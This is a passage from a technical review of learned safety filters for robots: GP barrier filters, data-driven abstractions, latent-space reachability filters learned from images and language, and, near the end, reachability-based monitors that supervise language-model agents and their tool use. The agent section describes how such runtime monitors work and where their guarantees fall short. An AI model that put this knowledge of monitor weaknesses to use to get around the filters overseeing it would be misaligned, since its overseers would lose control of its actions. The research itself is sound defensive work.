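Cai and Vasile avoid the grid by handling the safety and goal parts of such a task separately. They write the formula as □φ_safe ∧ φ_g, where φ_safe is true when the state is in a given safe set and φ_g describes the goals. They use a barrier filter with a GP model to enforce □φ_safe, and reinforcement learning to try to satisfy φ_g.

The learner receives a reward when the automaton makes progress. It uses a separate neural network for each mode, so each network only has to learn one stage of the task. For repeated tasks, Cai and Vasile add a list of the goals still to be visited in the current round. Without this list, a policy that always takes the same action in the same state would fail, because a cart in the middle of its track must go left or right depending on which goal remains. The number of possible lists can grow quickly. Ten targets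 that can be visited in any order have 1,024 possible sets of unvisited targets, compared with about ten modes when the order is fixed.

According to the theorem, the filter keeps the state in the safe set with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ, where n is the number of state coordinates. With δ = 0.05 and four coordinates, this lower bound is about 81%. The theorem requires that the engineer supply a valid barrier function and that the filter always be able to satisfy the barrier condition. Otherwise the guarantee weakens as it does for Cheng and colleagues' filter.

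The goals have no comparable guarantee. Under one theorem, the policy with the highest reward also has the highest probability of satisfying the formula if the discount factor is close enough to 1. But that probability may still be low, and Cai and Vasile acknowledge that neural network training may stop at a worse policy. The safety part is also limited to a fixed set of states, so the rule about the workshop door would be rewarded but not guaranteed.

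During training, every correction by the filter brings a penalty and counts as a violation in the automaton, even though the system stayed safe. This teaches the policy to avoid situations where the filter intervenes. It could also discourage safe behaviour, because barrier filters start correcting before the state reaches the edge of the safe set.

Cai and Vasile tested the method in simulations of a cart and pole, a pendulum and a car-like robot, with errors of 25% to 40% in the models' physical constants. Some of these errors change the effect of the input, as in the pendulum experiment by Cheng and colleagues, but the theorem assumes that the error depends only on the state. In the largest task, a rover had to visit ten places near a Martian crater in order, return to the start and repeat the tour without entering the crater. The separate networks succeeded more often than a single one,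 especially on repeated tasks, and the penalty for corrections made the policies safer. For the repeated rover tour, adding the filter and the penalty increased training time from 22.7 to 40.4 hours.

### Building the table from samples

Recent work on finite models has reduced the computation the grid requires and the dependence on the RKHS norm. *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Nazeri, Badings and colleagues, 2025) needs only noisy transitions and an upper bound on the system's Lipschitz constant to find controllers for tasks such as reaching a target while avoiding obstacles.

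*Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues, 2026) also replaces the GP with counting. Each recorded transition shows where one state in a cell went under one unknown disturbance. The Lipschitz constant is then used to compute an interval that contains where every other state in the cell would go under the same disturbance. If the constant is 1.2 and the farthest state in the cell is 0.05 away, the interval extends 0.06 to either side of the measured next state.

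They then count how many of these intervals lie entirely inside the next cell and how many touch it. Suppose that out of 1,000 transitions, 900 intervals lie inside and 960 touch. The probability of moving to that cell is then between about 0.85 and 0.98, if each bound is allowed a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. Smaller cells narrow the gap between the two counts, but each cell then contains fewer samples.

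This method also separates the two kinds of uncertainty. With confidence 1 − β over the data, all the intervals in the table are correct. When they are, the controller satisfies the formula with at least the computed probability. The remaining randomness comes from disturbances that are new at every step, so a second attempt can succeed where the first failed. The guarantee covers all controllers that use the table, so the engineer can use the same data to choose the best one.

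The 2026 method saves memory by storing a separate distribution for each coordinate of the next state, whereas older tables stored an entry for every combination of coordinate values. With four coordinates and 20 intervals on each, a full table needs about 51 billion numbers per action, and the separate distributions need about 26 million. Both methods have the same 160,000 starting cells.

Nazeri and colleagues tested the method on five systems, the largest a planar robot with four state coordinates. It used up to 23 times less memory than an earlier method and raised the guaranteed probability of success by up to 25 percentage points. The method is valid only if the disturbances on different coordinates are independent of each other. A gust that pushes a drone sideways and tilts it at the same time would violate this assumption.

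The tables remain conservative because they allow the worst probabilities within the limits at every step, even if no single system could behave that way. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) develops two tighter kinds of finite model for known dynamics, but leaves learning these models from data to future work. All these methods also need a map of the labelled regions and a finite list of inputs. Nazeri and colleagues, for example, divide the input range into boxes and use only the centre of each box.

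### Deadlines

A finite table can handle a simple deadline in time steps. To find the probability of reaching D within k steps, the computer stops the calculation after k rounds. More complicated timing requires adding a counter to the memory, and a counter from 0 to 60 multiplies the number of modes by 61.

STL methods usually plan ahead with a model instead of using the table. In *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Kapoor, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh (2020) train a neural network to predict the next state and search for inputs that give the predicted trajectory the highest robustness. Their controller moved a simulated robot arm to its target in every test. The arm has 16 state coordinates, far more than the grids can handle. But the network gives a single prediction without an error bound, so a positive predicted robustness doesn't prove that the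 real trajectory satisfies the formula. They also use only a part of STL that has no time limits.

Robustness can be a misleading objective when a formula mixes units. For a cart and pole, Kapoor and colleagues required the cart to stay within 0.1 of the centre and the pole within 12 degrees of upright. The robustness is the smaller of the two margins. The cart's margin is at most 0.1, so if the angle is in degrees, the pole affects the robustness only when it is within 0.1 degrees of its limit. Dividing each margin by its largest possible value would avoid this.

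*Safe Control under Uncertainty* (Sadigh and Kapoor, 2015) puts probabilities into the temporal logic formula. Each basic condition, such as keeping clear of an obstacle whose position is uncertain, must hold with a chosen probability, and the estimate of how likely it is to hold improves as sensor data arrive. The controller plans with known dynamics, so the uncertainty is about the machine's surroundings rather than its motion.

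*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) cites model-free reinforcement learning methods for STL tasks, and a method that uses conformal prediction to account for other moving agents. Using STL as a reward removes the need for a grid, but guaranteeing a timed formula under unknown dynamics still requires a bound on the error along the whole trajectory. SafeMPC's ellipsoids provide such a bound for a fixed planning horizon. If every trajectory inside the ellipsoids met the deadline, the plan would satisfy the formula with the same probability as the GP's confidence bound, but wide ellipsoids could rule out many plans that would work.

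## Safety requirements learned from images and language

A temporal-logic formula combines simple conditions such as "the robot is in region A", and the engineer must define each one in terms of measured quantities. This is nearly impossible for many everyday accidents. Whether an open bag of sweets spills depends on the shape of the soft bag and the position of every sweet inside, which a camera can't see. But anyone can tell from a photograph whether there are sweets on the table.

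*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) uses photographs labeled as failures as the safety specification. Its latent safety filter is a reachability filter for robots that have only camera images and joint readings. The engineer supplies recordings of the robot and labels the images that show a failure.

### Building a filter from camera images

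A world model provides the state and the dynamics model that the filter needs, using two neural networks. An encoder compresses the current images into a list of numbers, the latent state z, and a transition network predicts the next latent state from z and the robot's action. Both networks learn from recordings, without equations of motion. The latent state had 544 numbers in one experiment and about 98,000 in another.

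A third network, the failure classifier ℓ(z), replaces the margin l(x). It should be positive for safe images and negative for failures. Training minimises the average of max(0, δ − ℓ(z)) over the safe images plus the average of max(0, δ + ℓ(z)) over the failures. With δ = 1, an image with a score of 0.3 has a loss of 0.7 if it is safe and 1.3 if it shows a failure. Without δ, a classifier that scored every image zero would have no loss. The score doesn't measure distance, so an image with a score of 0.6 isn't necessarily twice as far from a spill as one with 0.3.

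The classifier detects a spill only when the sweets are already on the table. To find the states from which a spill is inevitable, Nakamura and colleagues apply the reachability recursion to z instead of x, and average V over the possible next latent states z′. The averaging makes a difference only if the world model's predictions are random. They use reinforcement learning to train V and a safety policy on a discounted version of this recursion. The training uses only simulated runs inside the world model, so the robot doesn't have to spill more sweets. Each run starts from a recorded image, because an arbitrary z might not correspond to any real scene. In the first experiment, the runs stopped after 25 steps, before the predictions could drift too far from the data.

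On the robot, the filter allows the proposed action if its V(z′) exceeds a threshold and otherwise switches to the safety policy, as other reachability filters do. In theory the threshold could be zero, but Nakamura and colleagues set it to 0.4 in simulation and 0.3 on the real robot to allow for errors. *When World Models Lie* (2026) also leaves the user to choose this threshold.

### Cars, blocks and sweets

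The first test used a simulated car that had to steer around a round obstacle. The car's state has only three coordinates, so a grid computation gives the correct answer for comparison. The image-based V wrongly classified 0.3% of all states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. A network trained on the exact state wrongly classified 1.1% as safe and 0.8% as unsafe. From 250 starting states where safety was possible, the image-based safety policy kept the car safe 240 times and the exact-state policy 246 times.

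Nakamura and colleagues then trained a world model on recordings without any right turns. The new filter classified states as unsafe if the car could escape only by turning right. In this case the missing data made the filter too cautious.

In the second test, a simulated robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. In one recorded failure, V became negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, and they lay flat at step 28. The task policy came from DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains inside a world model, and its reward penalized knocking blocks over. The comparison also included SQRL, which learns the risk of a violation and rejects actions whose risk exceeds a threshold.

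| Method | Lifted safely | Knocked a block over | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Each row covers 50 runs, so the latent filter reduced failures from 18 to 10, though part of this difference could be chance. SQRL is more clearly sensitive to its threshold, because halving the threshold made the arm leave most runs unfinished.

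The third test used a real robot arm and an open bag of Skittles. The world model learned from 1,300 recordings: 1,000 of random movements, 150 of lifts without a spill and 150 of spills. People labelled the failures. When a human operator controlled the arm, the filter blocked a sharp pull on the closed end of the bag, slowed sideways swings and allowed a lift by the open end.

The same filter then supervised two diffusion policies that imitated human demonstrations. One had learned from careful lifts, and the other from demonstrations that lifted the bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed on the inside so that nothing fell out. The second policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills involved a single sweet, and the fourth lost 24% of the bag's contents. The careful policy spilled one sweet in each set of 15 runs, with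 and without the filter.

With four spills in 15 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true spill rate is about 8% to 55%. The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and with a black cloth on the table, but it failed to prevent spills from bags of M&M's, which are stiffer and have different contents. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder recognised the similarity between the bags, but the transition network had learned only how a Skittles bag moves.

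### What happens to the proof

In an exact reachability filter, V ≥ 0 proves safety because the margin is correct, the model covers every permitted error and the solver computes V accurately. A latent filter learns the margin, the model and V, and an error in any of them can invalidate the proof.

In the running example, suppose the state must stay within |x| ≤ 1.5, but the classifier puts the limit at 1.7. Full correction can hold the state at 1.7 even with model errors of up to 0.1, so the filter would allow the system to stay there, violating the requirement.

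Now suppose the classifier reproduces the original limit of |x| ≤ 3 exactly, but the world model predicts that the state grows by 10% per step when it actually grows by 20%. From x = 3, the model predicts that full correction brings the next state to at most 2.9. The filter would therefore accept the whole permitted range, although no controller can guarantee safety beyond |x| = 2.

Even with a perfect classifier and world model, V is only an approximation, as it was for DeepReach. Lin and Bansal could measure V's approximation error because they had a trusted simulator in which to run the safe controller from many states. No such simulator exists for a bag of sweets, and a test inside the world model would repeat the world model's mistakes.

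Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, found another weakness in V. Reinforcement learning that uses only data from the safety policy gives inaccurate values for the task policy's actions, which are the ones a filter has to evaluate. They wanted to replace the abrupt switch between the two policies with small corrections, as a barrier filter does, but found that the value functions from current latent methods were unsuitable for this.

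The average in the recursion can also hide a risk. Suppose an action leads to a state with V = 1 in 90% of cases and V = −5 in the other 10%. The average is 0.4, so the action looks safe although it leads to certain failure one time in ten. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy suggest that the worst of several sampled predictions could be used instead. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) points out that filters relying on a single nominal prediction may not be robust when the dynamics are uncertain, and it adds disturbances to the latent model.

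Some errors arise before any prediction. For example, a hot pan and a cold pan can look the same to a camera. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) explains that if a safe and an unsafe state share one latent state, the filter has to make the same decision for both, so it either blocks the safe one needlessly or allows the unsafe one.

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) studies such hidden conditions in tasks that include melting wax. Its failure classifier also trains the encoder, so that z should retain the information relevant to safety. Training was slightly unstable, so the results come from the best version of each filter, not necessarily the final one. An engineer who can't test every version on the machine might end up with a worse filter.

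### Counting unfamiliar predictions as failures

A world model can make a confident prediction about something that never occurred in its training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows this with a car that must avoid a rectangle. The training data never showed the car inside the rectangle. When the car drove into it, the world model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place elsewhere. The predicted image looked normal, so checking the predicted state alone wouldn't have revealed the error.

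Their method, UNISafe, therefore measures how familiar the combination of state and action is. It trains several networks to predict a Gaussian distribution of the next latent state, and calculates

u = H(average of the distributions) − average of H(each distribution)

where H is an entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If all the networks predict the same wide distribution, u is zero, because the outcome is random but the networks agree about it. For two networks that predict one coordinate with the same standard deviation, u is 0.38 if their means are two standard deviations apart and approaches 0.69 as they move further apart.

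UNISafe then replaces the margin ℓ(z) with

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where κ is a positive scaling factor. Any prediction with u above the threshold ε now counts as a failure. The recursion does the rest, and the filter steers the robot away from states that lead unavoidably to unfamiliar situations.

Conformal prediction chooses ε using recordings that the networks haven't trained on. For each recording, it finds a level that only a small share of the values of u exceed. With 99 recordings and a permitted error of 5%, ε is the 95th smallest of these levels. For a new recording from the same source, there is then at least a 95% chance that no more than that small share of its values of u exceed ε. This limits false alarms in familiar situations, but a safety proof would need a limit on how many dangerous, unfamiliar situations go undetected, which this method doesn't provide.

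The share of unsafe states the filter recognises depends heavily on the threshold ε. In a test where the car never entered the forbidden region in the recordings, the filter recognised 95% of the unsafe states, but only 43% when Seo and colleagues raised ε by 0.3.

They also tested UNISafe on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Each row of the table covers 1,000 starting positions.

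| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Share of actions filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent filter without uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with a measure that includes randomness | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe prevented a third of the failures that remained with the original filter, but it intervened about five times as often. A filter that also avoids outcomes that are merely random (last row) had slightly fewer failures, but the arm often didn't finish.

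Seo and colleagues tested UNISafe on a real robot playing Jenga by replaying 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse. UNISafe led to fewer collapses than the filter that did not account for uncertainty. Seo and colleagues say their statistical assurance covers only the detection of unfamiliar predictions, not the whole filter. The networks can also agree on a wrong prediction, as can those in the neural ensembles that replaced GPs in expected-cost methods.

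### A photograph as the constraint

A latent filter with a fixed classifier has to learn a new classifier and a new V whenever the requirement changes. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo, et al., 2025) lets the user specify the requirement at runtime with a photograph of an outcome to avoid. For a robot sweeping a table, the photograph might show objects in a corner that should stay clear.

AnySafe encodes the photograph as a latent state z_c and treats every state too similar to it as a failure. To compare two latent states, Agrawal and colleagues first pass both through a small network trained on pairs of images with known similarity, because raw latent states can be similar for reasons unrelated to the requirement. They then measure similarity as the cosine of the angle between the two resulting vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. During training,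 random images from the recordings serve as constraints, so a single value function V(z; z_c) covers many requirements.

Conformal prediction again sets the threshold, but using labelled pairs of images that show the same failure. This guarantees that the similarity measure will recognise at least a chosen share of new pairs like these. Unlike the threshold in UNISafe, this one limits missed failures. However, the filter applies the threshold to V, and Agrawal and colleagues have to assume that the errors in V are small.

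In simulation, a car had to avoid positions specified by 50 different images. Of the starting states from which the car could stay safe, the safety policy kept it safe in 92.4%, compared with 90.8% for a filter with one fixed constraint. Without the extra network for similarity, the rate fell to 83.6%. The calibration also controlled how close the car came to the positions it had to avoid. When the labels counted positions within 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5 metres as failures, the car's closest approach averaged 0.38, 0.48 or 0.57 metres, respectively.

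Agrawal and colleagues then tested AnySafe on a real arm that swept objects across a table. They replayed 30 sweeps towards forbidden areas, and with AnySafe the objects were too close to those areas less than 2% of the time. They also compared AnySafe with three fixed filters, each for one area. Only AnySafe detected a violation when the photograph showed a place between two of these areas.

AnySafe has been shown to work only for images like those in the world model's training data. It also needs a graded measure of similarity. In these experiments, that measure came from the objects' positions. For a torn bag or a spilled drink, an engineer would first have to decide what makes two failures similar.

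### The choice of vision network

Tabbara and colleagues tested how much the encoder matters by building filters on five vision encoders that other researchers had trained on large image collections. They compared them in three simulated tasks, with 50 runs each. Training the encoder further, together with the filter, reduced violations in 16 of 18 cases.

The best network overall was a version of DINOv2 that summarises an image in one short vector. With further training, it reduced the average number of unsafe steps per run from 4.98 to 0.42 for a humanoid robot placing an apple in a bowl, and from 8.18 to 0.60 for a car avoiding two obstacles. In the third task, where a car had to reach a goal among hazards, unsafe steps fell from 61 to 31, but the share of runs that reached the goal also fell, from 100% to 26%.

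Of the 36 filters that used an unchanged vision network, 12 led to more unsafe steps than the task policy had without a filter. An exact reachability filter can't add unsafe steps if the robot starts in a safe state, but a learned safety policy can take over unnecessarily and then cause an accident.

A good failure classifier didn't guarantee a good filter either. A longer DINOv2 representation gave some of the best classifiers on all three tasks but never the filter with the fewest violations. Tabbara and colleagues suspect that its many redundant numbers make V harder to learn. An engineer therefore has to test the complete filter rather than rely on the classifier's accuracy on labelled images.

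### Rules from language and common sense

Some requirements, such as "don't carry water over the laptop", are easier to state in words than to show in an image. Schoellig and colleagues call these commonsense specifications. They cite recent work on robot arms that derive constraints from scene understanding and on navigation filters that take language instructions. Agrawal and colleagues also cite a 2025 method that updates a robot's constraints from natural-language feedback.

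One way to enforce such a rule is to translate it into geometry. Suppose a language model receives a list of the objects in a kitchen and returns the rule about the laptop. A vision system locates the laptop, which measures 36 by 25 centimetres. The cup has a radius of 4 centimetres, and the laptop's measured position may be off by up to 3 centimetres, so the centre of the cup must stay out of a rectangle of 50 by 39 centimetres around the laptop. A barrier filter can treat this rectangle like any other obstacle, with whatever guarantee the filter normally provides.

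However, the guarantee doesn't ensure that the rectangle was chosen correctly. A wider margin can allow for an error in the laptop's position, but not for a vision system that mistakes the laptop for a tray or a language model that doesn't list the rule. No error bound in the earlier sections covers mistakes of this kind.

To translate a requirement into geometry, someone must also be able to define its conditions. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy note that earlier methods could derive temporal-logic formulas from language or demonstrations, but only by using hand-designed conditions on known state variables. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) pursues filters that combine language with a latent state. As with AnySafe, the difficulty is keeping V accurate for requirements that differ from those in the training data.

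### Filters for language-model agents

The same construction can supervise software agents that carry out tasks through text commands. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) observes that most safeguards for such agents block proposed outputs they classify as unsafe. But blocking an output can itself be unsafe, for example when an agent is steering a car towards an obstacle and refusing to act causes the crash.

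This filter's latent state encodes the recent history of text observations and actions. The margin measures consequences in the world, and for a shopping agent it could be the user's bank balance minus the monthly cost of living. Reinforcement learning trains a language model to estimate V and to propose a safe alternative when the agent's own action would lead to failure. The filter doesn't need access to the agent's weights, so one filter can supervise different agents.

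Pandya and colleagues tested this in simulated driving, online shopping and driver assistance. Their filters predicted failures more accurately than safeguards trained on text labels, and they steered agents away from collisions and bankruptcy without reducing task performance. The training uses the same kind of discounted recursion as the robot filters and averages over possible next states, so it doesn't prove that a particular agent is safe.

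*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) uses an agent's logs to build a filter that should keep the probability of an unsafe outcome in a task of limited length below a chosen ceiling. This guarantee is meant to hold for every agent that respects the filter. The tests applied a single filter, built from a scripted agent's logs, to that agent and to three language models.

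### Guarantees or learned safeguards

Latent filters can arguably be called safety guarantees. They come from a rigorous theory, and Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy note that an exact solution would give an assurance relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier. Practical versions of GP methods also often fail to meet the conditions of their theorems, for example when they set β to 2.

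But for a GP, a valid norm bound B and the larger β would restore the theorem. A corresponding guarantee for a latent filter would require bounds on the world model's error for every latent state and action, and on the errors of the classifier and V. None of the latent filters for robots comes with such bounds, so "learned safeguard" is the more accurate term. Nakamura and colleagues say that their own implementation lacks formal assurances.

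Testing could still support a weaker, statistical guarantee, such as an upper limit on the spill rate. This guarantee would hold only for the tested policy, bags and starting positions, because another policy could take the robot to states where the filter is wrong. It would lack the main advantage of a filter, which is that the policy can change without a new proof.

When a limit must be strictly enforced, an engineer can place a conventional filter after the latent one. The latent filter is meant to prevent spills, and a barrier or reachability filter with a valid model then checks the resulting action for collisions. The second filter's proof holds whatever the first one does, but its corrections may occasionally spill the sweets.
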